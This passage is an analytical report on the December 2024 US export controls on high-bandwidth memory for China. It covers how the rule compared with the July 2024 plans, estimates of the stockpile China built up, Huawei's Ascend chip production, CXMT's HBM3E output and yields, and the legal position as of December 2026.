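Entry 3A090.c does not cover co-packaged chips, which combine HBM and a processor in one package, if their main function is processing. BIS reasoned that the existing processor controls already covered them. The July report had left open whether Nvidia could keep selling its H20, which contains Samsung's HBM3, in China. Under this exclusion, it still could in December 2024, but Huawei could not legally buy the same memory for its Ascend chips.

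The exclusion does not cover HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that only controls the memory and passes data in and out. Without this provision, a manufacturer could have attached such a chip to each stack and called the result a processor. CSIS cites the provision as the reason the H20 was excluded from the new control, but the provision widens the control. The H20 was excluded because its main function is processing.

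CSIS expected the exclusion to help Nvidia, because Nvidia's Chinese competitors would lose access to foreign HBM and Nvidia would not. The rule made it harder for China to build AI chips but did not stop it from importing HBM inside other companies' products.

### How the final rule differed from the July plan

The final rule kept most of the HBM plan that Bloomberg had described in July. The table compares the two, along with the equipment measures that Reuters reported the same day.

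| | Plan as reported in July 2024 | Rules issued on December 2, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM scope | HBM2 and every later generation | All stacks above 2 GB/s per mm², with an exception below 3.3 |
| Legal authority | Unclear; possibly a foreign direct product rule | The existing advanced-computing foreign direct product rule |
| HBM inside AI chips | Undecided | Outside 3A090.c; processor controls apply |
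| DRAM threshold | Lower than before | Based on cell area and memory density |
| HBM tools | New limits | Controls on tools for through-silicon vias |
| CXMT | A target of the DRAM and tool limits | Not on the Entity List |
| Entity List additions | About 120 | 140 |
| South Korea | Exempt from the equipment rule | Not on the exemption list |

The DRAM threshold determines which Chinese memory factories face the strictest limits on buying equipment. The old test counted DRAM as advanced if its half-pitch was 18 nanometers or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that factories could fit much more memory into the same area without meeting that test, by using more compact cells or stacking the dies. Under the new test, DRAM counts as advanced if each memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometers or if the chip or stack holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter.

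Stacking alone can push memory over the second limit. An eight-gigabyte HBM2 stack holds 64 gigabits on about 92 square millimeters, or about 0.7 gigabits per square millimeter. A Chinese factory that makes HBM2 can therefore count as advanced even if its DRAM dies use fairly old technology. The limit is in gigabits, but a note in the rule instructs companies to measure capacity in gigabytes. The same stack holds only about 0.09 gigabytes per square millimeter, so the limit covers HBM, as BIS intended, only if companies convert the figure to gigabits.

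The new tool controls cover machines used for two steps in making HBM. The first step is etching the deep, narrow holes for the through-silicon vias that connect the dies. The second is removing silicon from the back of the wafer until the ends of the vias show. BIS wanted to avoid restricting older packaging processes, so it limited the etching controls to machines that can quickly and evenly make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

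CXMT's absence from the Entity List was the biggest concession. Hawkins reported that officials had earlier considered listing six suppliers to Huawei but decided to list only some. CSIS believes CXMT was left off because it was too good a customer for the toolmakers. Its capacity had reportedly grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. CSIS also cites an unconfirmed DigiTimes Asia report that Japan argued forcefully against a listing. Both explanations fit the months of lobbying over equipment, but no official has confirmed either. CXMT still faced the new tool controls and the limits on advanced DRAM factories, but it avoided a license requirement that would have applied to the company whatever it was making.

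BIS did list Wuhan Xinxin, another Chinese company developing HBM, but made it the only company eligible for a new exception covering older equipment. Suppliers that use the exception must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm every year that the machines they installed are not making advanced chips. CSIS warns that Wuhan Xinxin could buy machines for older products and later use them for HBM, when it would be too late to take them back.

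The number of companies on the list is of little use for understanding the HBM measure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the 140 additions included chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies. CSIS notes that most were Chinese equipment firms and their subsidiaries.

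South Korea fared worse than the July reports had suggested. The final rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, from the new foreign direct product controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. Officials told CSIS that the omission gave Seoul a reason to adopt equipment controls, since a country with equivalent controls can also be exempted. CSIS thinks Seoul might prefer to let the US rule bind its companies, because China would then have less reason to retaliate against South Korea. Neither kind of exemption covers memory, so Samsung and SK hynix would have needed licenses for HBM even if South Korea had been on the list.

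## What has happened to China's supply of high-bandwidth memory since the rule?

South Korea soon said the December 2024 rule would have little effect on Samsung and SK hynix. China's Ministry of Commerce responded on December 3 by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which have both military and commercial uses, and by tightening its review of graphite exports. These measures put pressure on Washington but could not replace the Korean memory that Chinese chip designers were about to lose.

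Seoul's forecast fit SK hynix better than Samsung, which relied more on Chinese buyers. Samsung eventually found other buyers. It had 33 percent of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), and was selling more HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

### How much memory China stockpiled

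The best-known estimate of China's stockpile is SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million stacks, from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly and that the rest came from other suppliers and by other routes. About 7 million of Samsung's stacks shipped between the announcement on December 2 and the compliance date of December 31. SemiAnalysis blames the US government and the press for signaling the restrictions months in advance.

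Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so the stockpile would supply:

13,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip ≈ 1.6 million chips

This is a maximum because it assumes Huawei got every stack and wasted none. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip production, the research group Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the memory went to Huawei and that 80 percent of chips survive packaging. On those assumptions, 13 million stacks are enough for only about 1 million 910Cs.

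The figure of 7 million stacks in four weeks is hard to believe. Samsung had capacity for 45,000 HBM wafers a month in 2023. A wafer fits about 580 HBM2E-sized dies, enough for 72 eight-die stacks, so at that capacity Samsung could have made at most 3.3 million stacks a month, even if every die had worked. The company was expanding in 2024, but it would probably still have needed a large inventory to ship 7 million in four weeks. Patel and colleagues also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", and 7 million stacks over three months is more plausible.

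No public sales figures can confirm the total of 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI's analysis is not an independent check because it starts from the same number. CSIS separately made a vaguer estimate, reported by TrendForce, that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production. That is compatible with the 13 million figure. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, which have half as much memory, the year's production would have used about 6 million stacks, and 13 million would have lasted just over two years.

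Since the rule took effect, some foreign HBM has continued to reach Chinese chipmakers through unofficial channels, at up to several times the normal price.

### Korean memory in Huawei's chips

Physical evidence that Huawei was using Korean memory came in October 2025. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart several of Huawei's 910C processors and found parts from Samsung, SK hynix and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E from both Korean companies, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*. SK hynix replied it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it "continues to strictly comply" with export rules.

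A teardown can identify a part's maker and generation, and markings may show roughly when the factory made it, but neither shows who bought it, when, or how many times it changed hands. Until the end of 2024, most Chinese companies could buy HBM2E without a license. A stack in a 910C that Huawei assembled in 2025 might have come from another Chinese company's lawful purchase the year before, or entered China after the ban. Both suppliers' replies could be true in either case, because Huawei did not have to buy from them directly. The teardowns are therefore good evidence that Huawei depended on Korean HBM, but they cannot show that anyone broke the December 2024 rule.

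### What CXMT has managed to make

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of that year and then depend on CXMT. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They also thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E that year.

CXMT did make some HBM3E. On August 31, 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that production had begun in small quantities. According to a Reuters summary, CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, and the chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory with their processors. Two months later, however, Reuters reported that production had not yet begun. Its sources said that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers, and one source expected limited production to begin within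 two months. The August report may have described trial production.

In the same October article, two unnamed people familiar with the plans said that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. CXMT did not respond to questions, and SK hynix did not immediately comment on its own yield figure. If the figures are right, CXMT must process 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK hynix to make the same number of good chips of the same size. One of the sources also said that CXMT's memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than SK hynix's HBM3E in tests.

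Nobody has published a count of the stacks that CXMT made in 2026, but the available evidence suggests fewer than 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM could supply about 240,000 Ascend chips that year. Each would be a four-stack version of the new Ascend 950DT, for a total of 960,000 stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and all of the much smaller output of XMC (Wuhan Xinxin). This implies that CXMT would make about 1.1 million stacks, or somewhat more to allow for losses in packaging.

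Even this may be too high. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the AI chip. If CXMT began limited HBM3E production in November, most of the resulting processors would not be ready until spring 2027. CXMT might have supplied HBM3 sooner, since Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported a plan to mass-produce it in 2026. But on November 25, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Counterpoint's second-quarter revenue figures also fit this, with SK hynix, Samsung and Micron accounting for essentially the whole HBM market, although CXMT had 10 percent of the overall DRAM market.

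### How Huawei kept production growing

Huawei appears to have made more chips in 2026 than in 2025, contrary to the prediction that it would make fewer. Epoch AI estimates that its output nearly doubled, from 800,000 Ascend chips to 1.5 million. The 2026 figure matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory came from.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
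|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower DRAM, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM2E |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM obtained despite the controls |

So half of the chips probably contain no HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own design. Downing points out that the company names no source for the HBM it ships. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM, and its bandwidth is only 1,600 gigabytes per second, half that of the 910C.

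At that speed, a chip running a model that filled its 128 gigabytes of memory could generate at most about 12 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 25 on a 910C. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. During prefill, the chip can process many prompt tokens at once, so it does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. Huawei saves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

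The number of 910Cs depends on how much of the stockpile was left. Huawei's 80 percent share of 13 million stacks comes to about 166 million gigabytes. Epoch AI subtracts the memory used in late 2024 and 2025 for some 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including chips that failed in packaging. That leaves about 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes other foreign memory met part of Huawei's needs in 2025. It acknowledges that this assumption is highly speculative, but without it Huawei would still have made well over a million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so 2027 would be the first full year without it.

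### Have the controls worked?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production in the near term. Huawei's decision to build half of the year's chips with slower memory supports this, since it would have had little reason to accept half the bandwidth if it could have bought enough HBM.

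Chip prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei, Cambricon and the smaller Chinese companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in 2026 as memory became more expensive, Reuters reported. The controls are only part of the reason, because HBM is scarce worldwide. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory planned for its next flagship processor, according to Epoch AI.

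The worldwide shortage also weakens the largest estimate of the controls' effect. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processors that Chinese factories could produce, compared with 300,000 under the controls. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million stacks, about three times the stockpile. Chinese buyers could hardly have found that many in a year when even Nvidia was short of memory. The controls have probably reduced Huawei's output substantially, but by much less than this comparison implies.

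Critics of the rule's timing have a good case. CSIS argued that the leak of the plan in the summer of 2024 gave Huawei "ample time to legally acquire HBM chips", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. "Legally" is too generous, because Huawei had been under its own restrictions since 2020, but other Chinese companies could buy freely. The four weeks between announcement and compliance gave buyers still more time. If 7 million stacks did leave in those weeks, an immediate cutoff would have reduced the stockpile to 6 million, enough for at most 750,000 910Cs. The actual stockpile supported most of Huawei's production in 2025 and more than a quarter of it in 2026.

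It is harder to show that the controls sped up Chinese production. The best evidence is CXMT's decision to start making HBM3E while most of its output was unusable. Reuters' sources said CXMT went ahead because Chinese chip designers could not get enough advanced memory. CXMT's HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign versions, so it would have struggled to find buyers if Samsung and SK hynix could have sold theirs freely. Chinese companies have also begun developing their own machines for assembling HBM.

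But CXMT's efforts started before the rule could have influenced them. It was working on HBM2 by mid-2024 and began developing HBM3E as early as that year. China's third national chip fund, launched in May 2024, invested $2 billion in the company, according to Patel and colleagues. The threat of controls may have encouraged some of this work, but AI had also made HBM valuable enough that any ambitious DRAM maker would want to sell it. The rule probably brought forward CXMT's first sales of HBM3E more than it improved the technology.

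The limits on chipmaking equipment, meant to stop CXMT from filling the gap, have been less complete than the limits on memory. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, and that it could still get advanced machines for making through-silicon vias from Japanese suppliers. BIS had still not listed the company in September 2025. CXMT has plenty of ordinary DRAM capacity it could convert to HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures used by Epoch AI, that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by 2028.

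If that expansion succeeds, HBM will gradually become less of a constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. By then, the weaker performance of Huawei's processors would increasingly be the main constraint. The forecast assumes that CXMT's yields, which are still low at 20 to 30 percent, will improve.

### The legal position in December 2026

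Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during trade talks in 2025. Patel and colleagues note that it did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines, and infer that China considered memory the tighter bottleneck. Beijing may also have asked for what it thought Washington was most likely to grant. Chinese chipmakers were still turning to unofficial channels for HBM in October 2026, so the controls were evidently not broadly relaxed.

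Washington has instead relaxed the rules for some finished processors that contain HBM. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in 2025, then allowed them again. In January 2026 it went further by agreeing to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case if the seller meets certain security requirements (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). An approved Chinese customer can therefore receive HBM3E inside an H200, while a Chinese chip designer that applies to buy the same memory stacks separately still faces a presumption of denial under the December 2024 terms.

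The temporary general license for HBM is due to expire on December 31, 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. No extension was apparent by December 5, though BIS could still issue one. If the license lapses, foreign-owned companies that use it to assemble and test HBM products in China will need individual licenses. BIS presumes approval for such companies, so they would face paperwork and delays more than a ban.

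If the temporary license lapsed, License Exception HBM would also narrow, because the Bureau of Industry and Security lets chips packaged under the exception exceed its performance limits only where the license permits the packaging. Huawei would lose nothing directly, because neither the license nor the exception lets it buy HBM for its own chips.
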